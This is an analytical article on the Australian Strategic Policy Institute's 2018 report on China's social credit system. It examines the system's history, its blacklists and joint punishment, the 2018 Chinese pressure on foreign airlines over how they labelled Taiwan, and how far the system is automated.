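# The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's 2018 report on China's social credit system

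## What is China's social credit system?

China's social credit system is a collection of government schemes that record whether companies, people and public bodies obey laws and rules, and reward or penalise them accordingly. In June 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published *Social credit: Technology-enhanced authoritarian control with global consequences*, a policy brief on the system by the China analyst Samantha Hoffman. In the chapter *China's social credit system*, Hoffman (2018) argued that the system is at its core a tool for making people and companies conform to the will of the Chinese Communist Party, and that its reach extends beyond China's borders.

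The Australian Government set up ASPI in 2001 to give ministers a source of advice on defence and strategy besides their own departments, and it still owns the institute. According to ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the Minister for Defence appoints the members of its governing council, who include a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. Most of its money is public. In the 2019–20 financial year, core funding from the Department of Defence made up 35% of revenue and other federal agencies supplied another 32% (ASPI, 2021). In 2023–24 those shares fell to 32.8% and 28.8%, while overseas governments supplied 14.1% and defence companies 3.6% (ASPI, 2025). The charter requires independence from government, and ASPI told an Australian Senate committee that it holds no views of its own, so its publications carry the opinions of the analysts who sign them.

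The 2018 brief is Hoffman's argument, but ASPI, which published it, had a known outlook. Australians were arguing that year over how far Beijing interfered in their politics, and the historian Brophy, in *Australia's China Debate in 2018*, described ASPI as a prominent source of specific warnings. According to her biography at the online magazine ChinaFile, Hoffman studies the Party's approach to state security. A specialist in Chinese banking or food regulation would probably have approached the system differently.

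### From bank records to a national plan

*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a survey by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, traces the system's roots to the early 1990s, when the authorities were trying to develop credit ratings for bank customers. Lending was hardest in the countryside, where many people and small firms had no financial records for a bank to check.

By 2007 the idea had spread from lending to business conduct in general. That year the State Council General Office, the office of China's cabinet, issued an early blueprint called *Some Opinions Concerning the Construction of a Social Credit System*. The office complained that unpaid bank debts, tax evasion, commercial fraud and counterfeit goods continued despite repeated bans. It wanted better records of borrowing, tax payments, contract performance and product quality. Finance was still the priority, but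 the document already included two parts of the later system. Departments were to share records through platforms that identified people and organisations by number, and they were to jointly punish those who broke promises. The document also created a standing conference of ministries to coordinate the work.

The system became famous through the State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). The cabinet released the plan on 27 June 2014 (China Daily, 2014), and it covered government affairs, commerce, social conduct and the courts. By 2020 China was to have the basic laws and standards for social credit, a network of credit records covering the whole of society, and working mechanisms of reward and punishment. The plan's provisions dealt with subjects as varied as coal mines, fireworks factories, doctors who take bribes, plagiarised dissertations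 and the professional records of vets. Officials were also to have files, and the State Council called the honesty of government the crux of the whole project.

The outline's 2020 date and its treatment of scoring later caused trouble for foreign readers. The year 2020 closed a planning period, but MERICS notes that much foreign coverage gave the impression that a single integrated system would start that year. In *Untrustworthy*, the American legal scholar Daum found no mention of a social credit score in the outline or in any other high-level authority on the subject. He is right about a general score for each citizen, but the outline does ask for ratings of how people behave online and blacklists for online fraud and rumour-mongering. A reader who started from that passage might understandably expect something bigger.

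Social credit is also hard to define because Chinese documents on it use terms that range in meaning from financial creditworthiness to obedience to the law and honesty, and no law defined the whole system. Daum divides the activity into three parts: financial credit reporting of a kind that many countries have, the enforcement of regulations through blacklists, and moral education about keeping one's word. A fraud conviction would matter to all three, but their aims and methods differ. Hoffman's brief and most of the dispute around it concern the enforcement part.

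### Whom the system covers and who runs it

The system mainly targets companies. MERICS links this to its purpose of restoring trust in Chinese products and markets after food and pollution scandals, breaches of labour law and widespread corruption. Foreign companies with a registered presence in China are covered on the same terms as Chinese ones. The system also covers social organisations, meaning non-governmental bodies of every kind, including foreign charities with an office in the country. For individuals, it deals mostly with unpaid debts, but also with serious breaches of other laws. Government bodies can get bad records too, for instance when a local authority defaults on a contract, but the system emphasises assessing and encouraging them more than penalising them. Party organisations are exempt.

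MERICS counted 47 institutions involved in shaping the social credit system. The State Council coordinates them, and the lead bodies are the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency) and the People's Bank of China (the central bank). Regulators for food, the environment, finance and other areas keep the records in their own fields. Provinces and cities add rules to suit local priorities.

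A company's file holds its basic registration details, its permits and administrative penalties, any irregularities, and any entry on an official list. This creates few new duties apart from more reporting. MERICS interprets the system as enforcing existing laws without placing new substantive obligations on anyone, but those laws include China's censorship rules.

The Chinese government introduced the unified social credit code, an 18-digit number that identifies each registered company or organisation across government databases, so that officials could match records held by different offices. Serious offenders used to move elsewhere and repeat the offence because officials there didn't connect them with their earlier records. Individuals didn't need a new number because they already had one on their identity cards. By 2021 the authorities had largely finished issuing the codes, including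 to foreign companies and NGOs. Despite its name, the code contains no rating. It serves as a company registration number, and firms receive one regardless of their record.

### Lists, joint punishment and one man's debt

The system has lists as well as files, and a person or company is either on a list or off it. A blacklist is a published list of serious offenders in one field, kept by a court or regulator. A red list names companies or people with good records, who may get quicker service from officials.

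Blacklists get their force from joint punishment, the rule that when one agency lists an offender, other agencies penalise the offender too. Ordinarily, a poor record has consequences only in its own field, so a careless food producer gets more food inspections. By contrast, in Daum's example, when the food regulator blacklists a company for selling tainted goods, the listing also counts against it if it applies to run a securities business. When a firm is blacklisted for what the rules call severe untrustworthiness, its legal representative and the staff directly responsible may be punished too.

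A private person is most likely to enter the system through an unpaid debt. Suppose a man borrows money from a business partner and never repays it. The partner sues, and the court orders repayment. The man owns a second flat but refuses to pay, so the court adds him to the judgment defaulter list, a blacklist of people and companies that do not comply with court judgments. He would not belong on the list if he had no means to pay. The Supreme People's Court has kept the list since 2013 and publishes it online.

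Other agencies now act on the entry. The man cannot buy an air ticket or make some other expensive purchases. The listing may also count against him if he applies for a professional licence or public funding, or bids for a government contract. The airline relies on the court's judgment about the debt instead of making its own.

Then he pays. The court takes his name off the list, and the restrictions that depended on the listing fall away.

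This case is ordinary, but travel bans are less typical of the wider system than their fame suggests. Daum describes them as essentially unique to the courts' list, and in 2019 Chinese lawyers were still debating how far they should go and how long they should last. Getting off other lists can be harder than paying a debt. Some entries lapse after a fixed time, but serious offences require "credit repair", a procedure for correcting the breach and clearing the record, and some names stay on a list indefinitely.

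Officials and institutions have also used the lists for purposes unrelated to the original offence. MERICS cites state schools that refused places to children whose parents were on the defaulter list. In Inner Mongolia, parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum faced threats of blacklisting. This case comes close to the political control that Hoffman had in mind, and it required only a list of names, not advanced technology.

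### What people confuse with the system

*The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, remarks on how much energy most major Western media outlets had put into warning of an Orwellian dystopia. Many readers came away with the idea of a single score that follows each citizen everywhere, which conflates the national blacklists with local points schemes, a commercial product and police work.

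Local governments run the points schemes, and a few dozen places have given residents a score for "personal integrity". People lose points for breaking the law, but Daum judged both the rewards and the penalties to be slight compared with what the law already provided. A drunk driver, for example, faces a far heavier penalty from the criminal court than from a lower score. Daum added that most residents had never heard of even the best-known schemes. Some cities did try to influence behaviour beyond what the law required, but according to MERICS those projects have since ended or become voluntary.

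Sesame Credit is a private scoring and loyalty scheme run by Ant, the payments affiliate of the online shopping company Alibaba. Since 2015 it has given users who sign up a score between 350 and 950, based on things such as their purchases and payments. Users with good scores may not have to pay a deposit on a hotel room or a hired bicycle. People had some reason to mistake it for the government's system, because in 2015 the central bank allowed eight companies, including Sesame Credit, to try out personal credit reporting, and journalists speculated that it would grow into a national score. The bank then declined to license any of the eight. Sesame Credit has had some connection with the government's system, since it has deducted points from people who defaulted on court fines. But MERICS found that private technology companies remained uninvolved in developing the official system.

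Police surveillance is a more serious concern, but it runs on separate systems. Chinese police have wide powers to investigate with few outside checks, and they have used facial recognition to profile the Uyghur minority. Social credit relies mainly on records of fines, permits and licences that government offices already produce. Daum thinks it hardly expands what the state collects, though he concedes that it can make tracking easier by gathering those records under one number and publishing some of them for a time. MERICS likewise attributes political surveillance of individuals to other domestic security programmes, which it says have advanced faster and under fewer limits than social credit.

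Hoffman defined social credit more broadly than Daum and MERICS, who go by the laws and policy documents that use the term. She began from what the party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs) could do with "social credit and the technology behind it". Her definition therefore includes real-time data collection inside China and abroad.

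## What did the report argue, and how did it fit ASPI's research?

Hoffman's premise was that social credit strengthens political control the Party already exercised. She wrote that the Party had pursued its opponents abroad for decades, and that under Xi Jinping its techniques and technology had changed but its tactics had not. In the brief's opening, which the newsletter Sinocism (2018) quoted, she complained that analysts often concentrated on a "credit record" or a domestic ranking of individuals. She saw social credit as part of a larger system of control that was tied to China's economic development strategy and would also affect foreign businesses and Chinese communities abroad.

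### Making conformity the rational choice

In Hoffman's account, the party-state collects data from the market as well as from its own offices, then combines and analyses it to monitor and rate how people and companies behave. It penalises those who step outside the limits it has set and rewards those who stay within them. According to Hoffman, it does not need to persuade everyone, as long as taking part becomes "the only rational choice".

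Suppose a foreign company sells in China and disagrees with Beijing on a political question. Changing a few words on its website is easy, and if refusing would bring inspections, fines and trouble with several agencies at once, the company will probably make the change, whatever its managers believe. Hoffman predicted that as more businesses complied, accepting the Party's claims would become an automatic decision and then a norm, and the public would come to treat the Party's account as the truth.

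The calculation depends on how widely a bad record is shared. A manager who expected only one small fine might well refuse. Hoffman's argument therefore holds only if data sharing and joint punishment work, or if companies at least believe they do.

She listed four uses of social credit and its technology. The party-state could control discussion in China and abroad so that the leadership's version of the truth prevailed. It could combine information from market and government sources to help it solve problems early and prevent threats to its control. It could collect real-time data inside and outside China to make better-informed decisions. It could also use solutions to social and economic problems to increase its political control.

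Hoffman argued that a useful service could still do political harm. Social credit might help with real problems, but in her view that only made the threat to civil liberties harder to see. She gave the example of Chinese student associations at foreign universities, which typically have ties to the Party and offer services such as picking up new arrivals at the airport. The lift helps newcomers, but Hoffman thought it also carried the message that the Party and its rules were everywhere.

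In one of her harsher examples, Chinese officials had harassed activists behind the slogan "Xi Jinping is not my president", along with their families, after messages appeared on the messaging service WeChat. She also found that officials had tried to make Chinese citizens abroad install surveillance devices in their businesses. She did not claim that a credit record played a part in any of these cases. They show how the Party already behaved, and she argued that social credit would give it new regulatory and legal tools for the same purpose.

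### Fact, plan and forecast

Some of what the brief described had already happened. Chan (2018) reported in the Business Insider article *It looks like China is extending its Black Mirror-like 'social credit system'* that every company with a Chinese business licence had needed a unified social credit code since January 2018. Companies' offences went onto a public national database, where they could more easily lead to further sanctions. Hoffman also cited China's aviation regulator, which had invoked credit rules in letters to foreign airlines about Taiwan, and the Japanese retailer Muji, whose fine over a Taiwan label appeared on its public record. These measures required only official letters and ordinary record-keeping, not advanced data analysis.

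Her claims about big data don't make clear how much of the system was running in June 2018. She wrote in the present tense that it "combines big-data analytic techniques with pervasive data collection", but in that chapter she named no working database that joined market and government records, and no software that assessed people automatically. She described what the system required and what it helped the party-state to do.

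Hoffman's evidence for the links between agencies was mostly official plans. *Grasping Power with Both Hands* (Hoffman, 2018), her October article for the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*, traced the aviation regulator's trial credit rules to the State Council's 2014 outline and its guideline on joint rewards and punishments. Under the rules, the regulator was to record serious offences on an aviation platform and share them with national platforms. She inferred that the aviation platform was "supposed to automatically feed" the national ones. That is a reasonable inference about the design, but it doesn't establish that the connection worked. Even a working connection would not amount to automated assessment, in which software makes the judgement, because an official would still decide whether an airline had been dishonest and the computer would pass the entry on.

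Hoffman's largest claims were forecasts. She said social credit had the "potential to interfere directly in the sovereignty of other nations", and that compliance would "eventually" become automatic, meaning that managers would comply out of habit, with no machine involved.

Hoffman didn't claim that China gave each citizen a single national score, but some newspapers that covered her work came close to saying so. Munro (2018) reported on the brief for the Guardian, and the passage quoted by the Australian site MacroBusiness (2018) described processes that "effectively grant subjects a social credit score". Chan wrote that the system was expected to assign citizens a trustworthiness score, but that for the time being it was split between pilot projects and a disparate set of blacklists. Hoffman's wording may have contributed to this impression, because she wrote that the system rates behaviour,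 and readers can easily picture a rating as a number.

### Social management and the Mass Line

Hoffman had developed the theory behind the brief before ASPI published it. She completed a doctoral thesis on the subject at the University of Nottingham in 2017, and MERICS published her paper of the same title that December. A later MERICS survey gave a much more modest account of social credit.

The theory centres on social management, which Hoffman understands as the Party's process for managing itself and society to stop threats before they grow. The phrase dates from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, and the five-year plan of 2011 made social management a key objective. Under Xi, officials have preferred the term "social governance", but Hoffman (2017), in *Managing the State*, treated the two as the same process. It includes allocating public resources and responding to natural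 disasters as well as suppressing dissent.

All of these count as security because the aim is to protect the Party's rule. The Government of Canada's *Big data and the social credit system*, an unsigned text on its website, follows very similar reasoning and defines stability as the capacity to manage problems so that they never grow beyond the Party's control. By that definition, a badly handled flood could become a matter of state security even if nobody affected by it opposed the Party.

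Hoffman traced social management to the Mass Line, Mao Zedong's method of leadership. Officials gather ordinary people's scattered ideas, turn them into a systematic policy, and explain it until people accept it as their own. The leadership still decides what the policy will be. Under Mao, the method relied on ideological campaigns and his charisma. After Deng Xiaoping's reforms loosened central planning, the Party needed other ways to secure participation, and Hoffman argued that it found them in economic development and better public services. She took the title of her October article from Deng's saying that China must grasp firmly with both hands, which she read as a call to make political control inseparable from prosperity.

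"Self-management" is the part of the theory that bears most directly on social credit. The Party wants people to take part in their own control by making the approved choice without being told. For example, someone uses electronic payment because it is convenient, and the same technology can supply the government with information. Someone else deletes a comment before posting it because the consequences might reach friends and family. Hoffman's *Managing the State* presented convenience and fear as working through the same systems. *Programming China* (Hoffman, 2017) likewise described "hard" and "soft" authoritarian methods that constantly act together. Hoffman saw the goal as a self-regulating system with a feedback loop between Party and society.

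The ambition to automate this process emerged in the late 1970s, long before the social credit system. Hoffman traced the basic ideas to about 1957, when the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen urged Chinese social scientists to take systems thinking seriously as a way to solve social problems. A 1984 report argued that a few individuals could no longer manage effectively alone, and that leaders needed information, data, systems analysis and decision-making models. Automation in Hoffman's work therefore includes software used to judge people, the flow of records between offices, and even the habits of citizens who have learned to police themselves.

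Meanwhile, the government had begun building information systems. Between 1984 and 1990, the State Council approved plans for national systems in about a dozen fields, including banking, taxation and civil aviation. In 1993, these plans grew into three projects: Golden Bridge for a national information network, Golden Gate for customs, and Golden Card for credit cards and electronic banking. The later Golden Shield project connected the Ministry of Public Security with its local bureaus. Police software could then link hotel check-ins and real-name registrations for travel and telephone services to law enforcement databases.

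From 2001, the police in Shanghai and other cities introduced grid management, which divides a city into small areas and gives each one staff who gather information and deal with problems early. Hoffman argued that social credit relied on the technology and organisation that grid management had created. She described the two systems together as "the attempted automation of social management".

This history differs from the one MERICS gives, which starts with banks needing a way to judge their customers. Both accounts cover the early 1990s, and Golden Card, a banking project, fits either. Hoffman's sources, largely Party documents and the archive of the *People's Daily*, are good evidence of what leaders wanted, but weaker evidence that they were already working towards social credit when they set up a customs network, which has obvious uses of its own. She wrote only that social credit was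 "perhaps" a goal much earlier, and attributed its timing mainly to better technology.

In 2017 she also saw two serious obstacles. If the Party gave its security agencies powerful tools, ambitious leaders might use them against rivals, as the former security chief Zhou Yongkang seemed to have done. The agencies were also poorly connected with one another, which made joint operations difficult. The Canadian text has a similar warning about local officials who misuse the systems they are supposed to connect. By comparison, the brief's chapter on the system reads as much more confident.

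### Social credit in ASPI's later research

The brief appeared when ASPI was publishing a good deal about Chinese technology. The same issue of Sinocism listed an ASPI paper by the analyst Elsa Kania on the close ties between American and Chinese AI research, and in October 2018 the institute published the study of university collaboration with Chinese military scientists that Brophy mentions. Fergus Hanson, who headed ASPI's cyber policy centre, also brought social credit into an argument about Australian policy, warning that the government's digital identity scheme needed strict legislation to prevent a Chinese-style system. The agency responsible publicly rejected the comparison, according to iTnews' *DTA attacks China-style social credit claims about Govpass digital identity*.

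In May 2019, Hoffman repeated her argument that the Party uses technology to make its control inseparable from development, this time in written testimony to the United States House intelligence committee, *China's Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism* (Hoffman, 2019). She now discussed social credit alongside smart cities, which use sensors, cameras and data analysis for policing and public services. ASPI had just published a map of Chinese technology companies' work abroad, and Hoffman cited its 75 smart-city security projects, most of which involved Huawei.

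Hoffman's testimony was more explicit than the 2018 chapter about the limits of the data. She said that commercial social credit apps and the police shared data with each other, but conceded that the information might be "vast and not entirely usable at present". She expected better analysis to make it useful for prediction later. At a conference in Singapore that September, RSIS (2019) recorded her saying that a political remark on WeChat could affect whether someone was seen as honest, because the data "filters into multiple products".

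Hoffman also became more concerned with who controls the story about China. In the brief she had noted that Chinese writers believed rivals, above all the United States, had politicised credit itself. She now cited a Chinese article claiming that American rating agencies could destroy a nation by downgrading it. Some Chinese writers proposed giving China's own rating agencies more influence abroad in response. Hoffman connected this with "discourse power", a country's ability to speak and be heard, and quoted the propaganda official Lu Wei, who had argued in 2010 that such power required collecting information from all over the world in real time.

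Some of the material on data collection abroad was speculative. Hoffman cited a 2015 article whose author imagined overseas "data courier stations", such as hotel chains, online shops and Confucius Institutes (Chinese-funded language centres), sending data to an analysis centre in China. The article is evidence that someone close to policy had the idea, not that anyone built the stations. Hoffman also reported that the Ministry of Public Security was developing social credit codes for Chinese people overseas, so that their records would be joined up when they came home.

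Her recommendations to Congress went beyond social credit. She wanted a long-term American strategy towards the Party, a review of export controls on emerging technologies, and sanctions on companies that enabled human rights violations. She also called for stronger privacy standards, with limits on how companies could export Americans' data and store it overseas.

Hoffman's *Engineering Global Consent*, which ASPI published in October 2019, was mainly about worldwide data collection. Her case study was Global Tone Communication Technology (GTCOM), a translation company whose state-owned parent answers to the Party's Central Propaganda Department. She argued that China had built a "massive and global data collection ecosystem". The South China Morning Post reported that promoting the social credit system, the whole subject of the 2018 brief, was one of several possible uses of the data, along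 with shaping international discussion and supporting military intelligence. Like the brief, the 2019 report discussed information gathered abroad and argued that the Party had to extend its power overseas to be secure at home. According to *Engineering consent*, Open Forum's summary of the argument, the Party considered threats from outside China at least as likely as threats from within.

A year later Hoffman edited an ASPI report on China's planned digital currency. According to the research catalogue APO, the report's main concern was the creation of what could be the world's largest central store of financial transaction data. Under the currency's "controlled anonymity", a shop might not learn who had paid, but the central bank could. Hoffman (2021) drew heavily on the report in testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Digital Currency Electronic Payment and Surveillance*,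 and again argued that the same data could be used both to solve everyday problems and to coerce people.

She gave the example of a Uyghur woman whom the Chinese authorities had arrested for financing terrorism. According to Australian media, the woman had sent money to her parents in Australia, who used it to buy a house. A traceable currency would help any government stop money reaching terrorists, but in China the authorities' definition of terrorism determines which payments look criminal, and better data would let them apply that definition more thoroughly.

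Hoffman was cautious about social credit in her testimony. When the commission asked how the currency might connect with it, she answered that no authoritative public source dealt with the question and that understanding of it was "at best extremely vague". She thought a link was logical because the central bank had a leading role in both projects. She said it would most likely concern financial credit information, and that the data would not necessarily flow automatically or in real time. In 2018 she had written that social credit already helped the party-state integrate market and government information, but in the testimony she treated this particular connection as a future possibility.

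Later work kept the broader framing of tech-enhanced authoritarianism. Hoffman's 2022 *Journal of Democracy* essay, *China's Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism*, has the same title as her 2019 testimony and discusses the threat that emerging technologies pose to democratic norms when a powerful authoritarian state wields them. The journal's author note identifies her by *Engineering Global Consent* and doesn't mention the social credit brief. A later ASPI report on what Chinese people think of surveillance, also listed by APO, describes a society-wide system of "tech-enhanced authoritarian governance".

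By December 2025 ASPI had turned to artificial intelligence. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines how China's new AI systems affect human rights. Hoffman is not among its eight authors, but the first author, Fergus Ryan, had worked with her on the map of technology companies and the digital currency report. ASPI describes the new report as showing how AI is turning China's system of state control into a precision instrument, used on its own population and on groups abroad. This is close to Hoffman's 2018 premise, with AI in place of social credit. The report's subjects include predictive policing and the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for censorship. Both use software to assess what people write or might do, which Hoffman had described in 2017 mostly as something the Party hoped to achieve.

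## Did social credit make foreign airlines change how they describe Taiwan?

China's credit rules were one of several threats that led foreign airlines to change how their websites described Taiwan in 2018, and probably not the decisive one. Many airlines had listed Taiwan, a self-ruled democracy that Beijing claims as part of China, among countries on their booking pages. Hoffman considered the episode the clearest example of social credit reaching beyond China's borders.

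The pressure began in January 2018. According to Creedy's *China and US clash over Taiwan directive to airlines* (2018), Delta Air Lines apologised for "an inadvertent error" after listing Taiwan and Tibet as countries. China's airline regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China, then told all foreign airlines to review their sites. Business Insider's *The White House called a letter China's aviation authority sent to 36* (2018) reports that Lufthansa changed its website, Qantas corrected what it called an error, and British Airways changed its site back and forth.

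On 25 April the regulator sent a second, more specific letter. The White House said it went to 36 foreign airlines, while Chan and Hong Kong Free Press (2018) said 44. United Airlines' copy is better known than the others because The Washington Post obtained it.

The regulator wanted United to write "Chinese Taiwan" or "Taiwan: province/region of China". United also had to include Taiwan in any map of China, in the same colour as the mainland. View from the Wing's *China Dictating US Airline Website Design and Award Charts* reports that United was not to class Taiwan as Southeast Asia when pricing frequent-flyer award tickets. The deadline was 25 May, and United was to send in a "self-rectification report" once it had made the changes.

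### What the credit threat meant

The regulator said it would "make a record of your company's serious dishonesty" if United refused. It cited Article 8, Section 11 of its trial credit measures for civil aviation, which had taken effect that January.

Article 8 lists 15 kinds of serious dishonesty. According to an English summary published by Conventus Law (2018), most concern safety or business conduct, such as accidents with dangerous goods, bid-rigging and operating without a licence. None mentions Taiwan. Section 11 covers anyone who can carry out a decision of the regulator but refuses or evades it, much as the courts' list covers debtors who can pay but won't. United's offence would therefore have been disobeying the regulator, whatever the order was about. An airline might have disputed whether a letter about website wording counted as a formal decision, but the clause was broad enough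 to be useful for enforcing political demands.

Hoffman wrote that, under Chapter 3 of the measures, the regulator would inspect a company with a record more often and penalise it as severely as the rules allowed. It would also share the record with national platforms such as Credit China and ask other agencies to add penalties. According to Conventus Law's summary, officials would also encourage other businesses to consider the record when setting prices, and an industry association could reprimand or expel the company.

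China described the rules in more detail to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, in *Introduction to the Credit Management Measures of Civil Aviation Administration of China* (2018). A blacklisted company would face limits or bans on new routes, flights and airport slots for one to three years. The rules applied to 177 foreign or regional airlines with flights to the mainland, so only a minority of them received the April letters.

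According to the same paper, the agreement requiring other authorities to punish companies on the aviation blacklist did not yet exist, and the regulator planned to draw it up in the second half of 2018. The proposed penalties included restrictions on founding financial institutions, issuing bonds and bidding for projects. Few of these would have worried an American airline that mainly wanted to keep flying to Shanghai. Joint punishment in aviation was still largely a plan when the airlines had to decide, but the regulator already had power over routes and slots.

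### Most airlines complied, and four bargained

The White House called the demands "Orwellian nonsense", and Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, warned Beijing against threatening Qantas. China's foreign ministry replied that foreign companies operating in the country should respect its sovereignty and obey its law. Most airlines complied. Qantas announced in June that it would adopt Beijing's preferred wording on its global websites, and Air Canada, Lufthansa and British Airways had also made the change before the final deadline of 25 July, according to Fortune (2018).

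Four US carriers held out until late July. United had passed its letter to the US government, and told the South China Morning Post that this was "a diplomatic issue to be resolved among governments". The US carriers then removed the references to Taiwan as a separate country without adding "China", so customers of American, Delta and United saw Taipei with no country after it.

American's chief executive, Doug Parker, called this "a nice solution for everyone". The travel blog Live and Let's Fly reported that the regulator disagreed and said the corrections were still incomplete. By the end of August, United had gone further and replaced its menu of countries with one of currencies, where visitors chose between the Chinese yuan, the Hong Kong dollar and the New Taiwan dollar. Taiwan's foreign ministry thanked the airline. Hong Kong Free Press considered the new menu compliant with China's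 demands, although the menu didn't include the wording the regulator had asked United to use.

Beijing made many of the 44 airlines call Taiwan part of China. The US carriers made a real concession by no longer calling Taiwan a country, but they didn't adopt Beijing's description of it. The often-repeated claim that Beijing made all 44 call Taiwan part of China, which the Macau Daily Times also printed, is therefore too strong.

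### Muji's coat hangers

The brief's other corporate example, the Japanese retailer Muji, involved much smaller stakes. Muji had sold 119 coat hangers in China with labels that gave Taiwan as the country of origin. In May 2018, the authorities fined it 200,000 yuan, a little over US$30,000. Munro reported that they relied on a provision of the advertising law against harming "the dignity or interests of the state". Muji paid the fine and destroyed the hangers.

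The violation still went onto the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, the public company register. Hoffman did not say that the entry had brought Muji any further penalties, and the only fine Muji is known to have paid came under an ordinary law. Social credit added publicity and a lasting record, which might matter more than the fine to a retailer with shops across China, though Muji had already given in by then.

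Muji's labels were on goods for sale in China, and almost any government would expect goods sold in its country to follow its labelling rules. The airline letters concerned websites read all over the world. This difference is important for Hoffman's largest claim.

### Did the letters interfere with other countries' sovereignty?

Hoffman expected automatic compliance to become "a norm that interferes with the sovereignty of other nations". An Australian booking a flight in Sydney would then read Beijing's position on Taiwan on an Australian company's website, with no Chinese official involved.

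The best evidence for Hoffman's argument is how far the demand reached. A source she described as knowledgeable but did not name said the US airlines had offered to build separate websites for China, and the Chinese authorities had refused. If that is right, the regulator wanted to control what airlines told customers who had no connection with China. US congressman Ted Yoho made a similar complaint in a letter to the three largest American carriers, quoted in the Taipei Times (2018), writing that the demands "falsely imply that Chinese law controls the carriers' global communications".

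But Beijing left governments free to make their own law and policy. Washington went on objecting, and nothing in the letters obliged it to change its position on Taiwan. China coerced companies by attaching a political condition to access to its market, and an airline could reject that condition if it was willing to accept the consequences. Whether this was also interference in the sovereignty of the United States or Australia depends on whether sovereignty includes a country's ability to protect its businesses from such pressure, and Hoffman's wording leaves that open. Taiwan had a more direct complaint, that the new labels damaged the island's sovereignty. Its aviation authority asked the airlines to change their sites back, and Taiwanese officials considered taking measures against those that refused.

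The word "automatic" doesn't describe the events of 2018 well. United consulted its government, the US carriers proposed alternatives, and British Airways could not settle on a label. The airlines were weighing the consequences and trying to concede as little as possible. This doesn't refute Hoffman, because she was predicting what would happen after years of such pressure. A fairer test would be whether airlines now starting flights to China use Beijing's wording before anyone asks them to.

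### How much work did the credit rules do?

The regulator could penalize a foreign airline without using a credit record. The Ministry of Transport's rules for certifying foreign carriers, *外国公共航空运输承运人运行合格审定规则* (2017), require a foreign airline to get the regulator's approval before operating flights to China. In September 2017, before the credit measures existed, the regulator barred six foreign airlines from adding flights because they were late too often (Luo, 2017, *Airlines, airports punished for delays*). The ban lasted about three months.

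Other authorities had their own ways to apply pressure. In January 2018 China shut down the hotel group Marriott's booking engines in the country. In *Civil Aviation Administration of China investigates Airlines*, the lawyers Werner and Fattorini linked the scrutiny of airlines to revised advertising rules, under which officials were looking more closely at foreign companies' marketing. In its letter to United, the regulator also warned that it would report the airline to the national internet office and law enforcement agencies.

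People who followed the dispute at the time seem to have had these older powers in mind. Alexander Wolf, a former US diplomat in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that he would expect China to retaliate by shutting down websites or banning routes. He saw no reason for the airlines to resist, since their priority was their shareholders. His explanation does not depend on social credit and would have applied equally in 2010. Several airlines had also begun changing their sites in January, three months before the letter that cited the credit measures.

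The combined threat worked, but the evidence doesn't show how much social credit contributed. The strongest argument for giving it some weight is that the regulator chose to cite it. Section 11 let officials treat a political demand as an ordinary compliance matter with consequences already laid down, so they didn't need a new law on how airlines describe Taiwan. Once the plans for joint punishment were in place, a dispute with one regulator under the same clause could also lead to penalties from others. In the airline case, social credit was the new legal tool that Hoffman had described.

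The airline case does not support the report's claims about big data. Under the credit measures, reports of dishonest conduct came from the regulator's offices and from members of the public. Some press accounts called the measures a credit score for airlines, but the regulator threatened to put United on a blacklist.

China's 2018 paper to ICAO describes one automated step, which applied to passengers. If the police or courts had punished someone for an offence such as forcing their way onto a runway, the regulator could put them on a no-fly list, and the ticketing system would reject their bookings for a year.

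### Did the regulator ever carry out the threat?

China probably never blacklisted any of the airlines over Taiwan. On 24 July 2018, the date of China's first paper to ICAO, the aviation blacklist held six people and one company, the operator of the airport at Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. That was one day before the final deadline and two months after the deadline in United's letter. The US carriers had missed the first deadline without being blacklisted.

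The following year, China updated ICAO on the regulator's credit work in *中国民用航空局信用管理工作的介绍* (2019). By 11 April 2019, the published lists had named a total of 14 people and two organisations. One of the organisations was listed under Section 11, the clause quoted to United. The paper does not identify it, so it could be a foreign airline, but at most one of the dozens of airlines threatened with this penalty had received it. The four US carriers, whose changes the regulator had called incomplete, cannot all have been listed.

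For a while, the case made foreign companies nervous about what would come next. In 2019 Axios' *Blacklisting foreign businesses in China* listed the airline letters as an early sign of trouble, along with an American chemicals company that had to start prepaying its phone bill in person. But Jake Parker of the US-China Business Council, which represents American firms in China, saw "not a lot of direct impact on U.S. companies yet". The US Congressional Research Service's *China’s Corporate Social Credit System* also gave the airlines as its example when it warned that officials could use corporate credit records for political purposes.

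Schaefer (2020) examined the system for a US congressional commission in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*. Fortune (2020) reported that she thought it "could evolve to disadvantage U.S. firms" as relations worsened, but played down the idea that Beijing was already using it as a weapon against foreign companies. David Morris was more worried. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he wrote for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that tension between Canberra and Beijing could bring credit penalties for Australian businesses. But he assumed that each company would receive a single score generated by an algorithm, which makes his forecast less reliable.

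National policy has since made an aviation blacklist harder to justify. The National Development and Reform Commission's current list of permitted credit penalties, *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）* (2025), requires every blacklist to have a basis in law or central policy and forbids departments to add their own. It has no separate blacklist for civil aviation. The 2024 edition had none either; the city of Yinchuan lists that edition's 42 blacklists in *严重失信主体名单汇总*. The 2025 edition has a general transport blacklist, which might cover airlines. It also lets regulators increase inspections of any business with a bad record, so a future letter to United could still include the mildest of the 2018 threats.

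## How integrated and automated is the system?

China has a huge central store of credit records on companies, and software now turns those records into grades. Officials and courts still decide who goes on a blacklist, and there is no national score for citizens. People arguing about the system often confuse data sharing with automated judgment, but departments can share records without using software to judge the people in them, and a city can calculate a score from its own files alone.

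A month before ASPI published Hoffman's brief, Creemers (2018), a researcher at Leiden University, drew on Chinese primary sources in *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems—So Far* to describe an "ecosystem of initiatives" run by central departments, local governments and private companies. These initiatives all attached consequences to behaviour. More than 40 departments and organisations helped enforce the courts' judgment defaulter list, but neither that list nor the other national blacklists used scores or algorithmic decisions.

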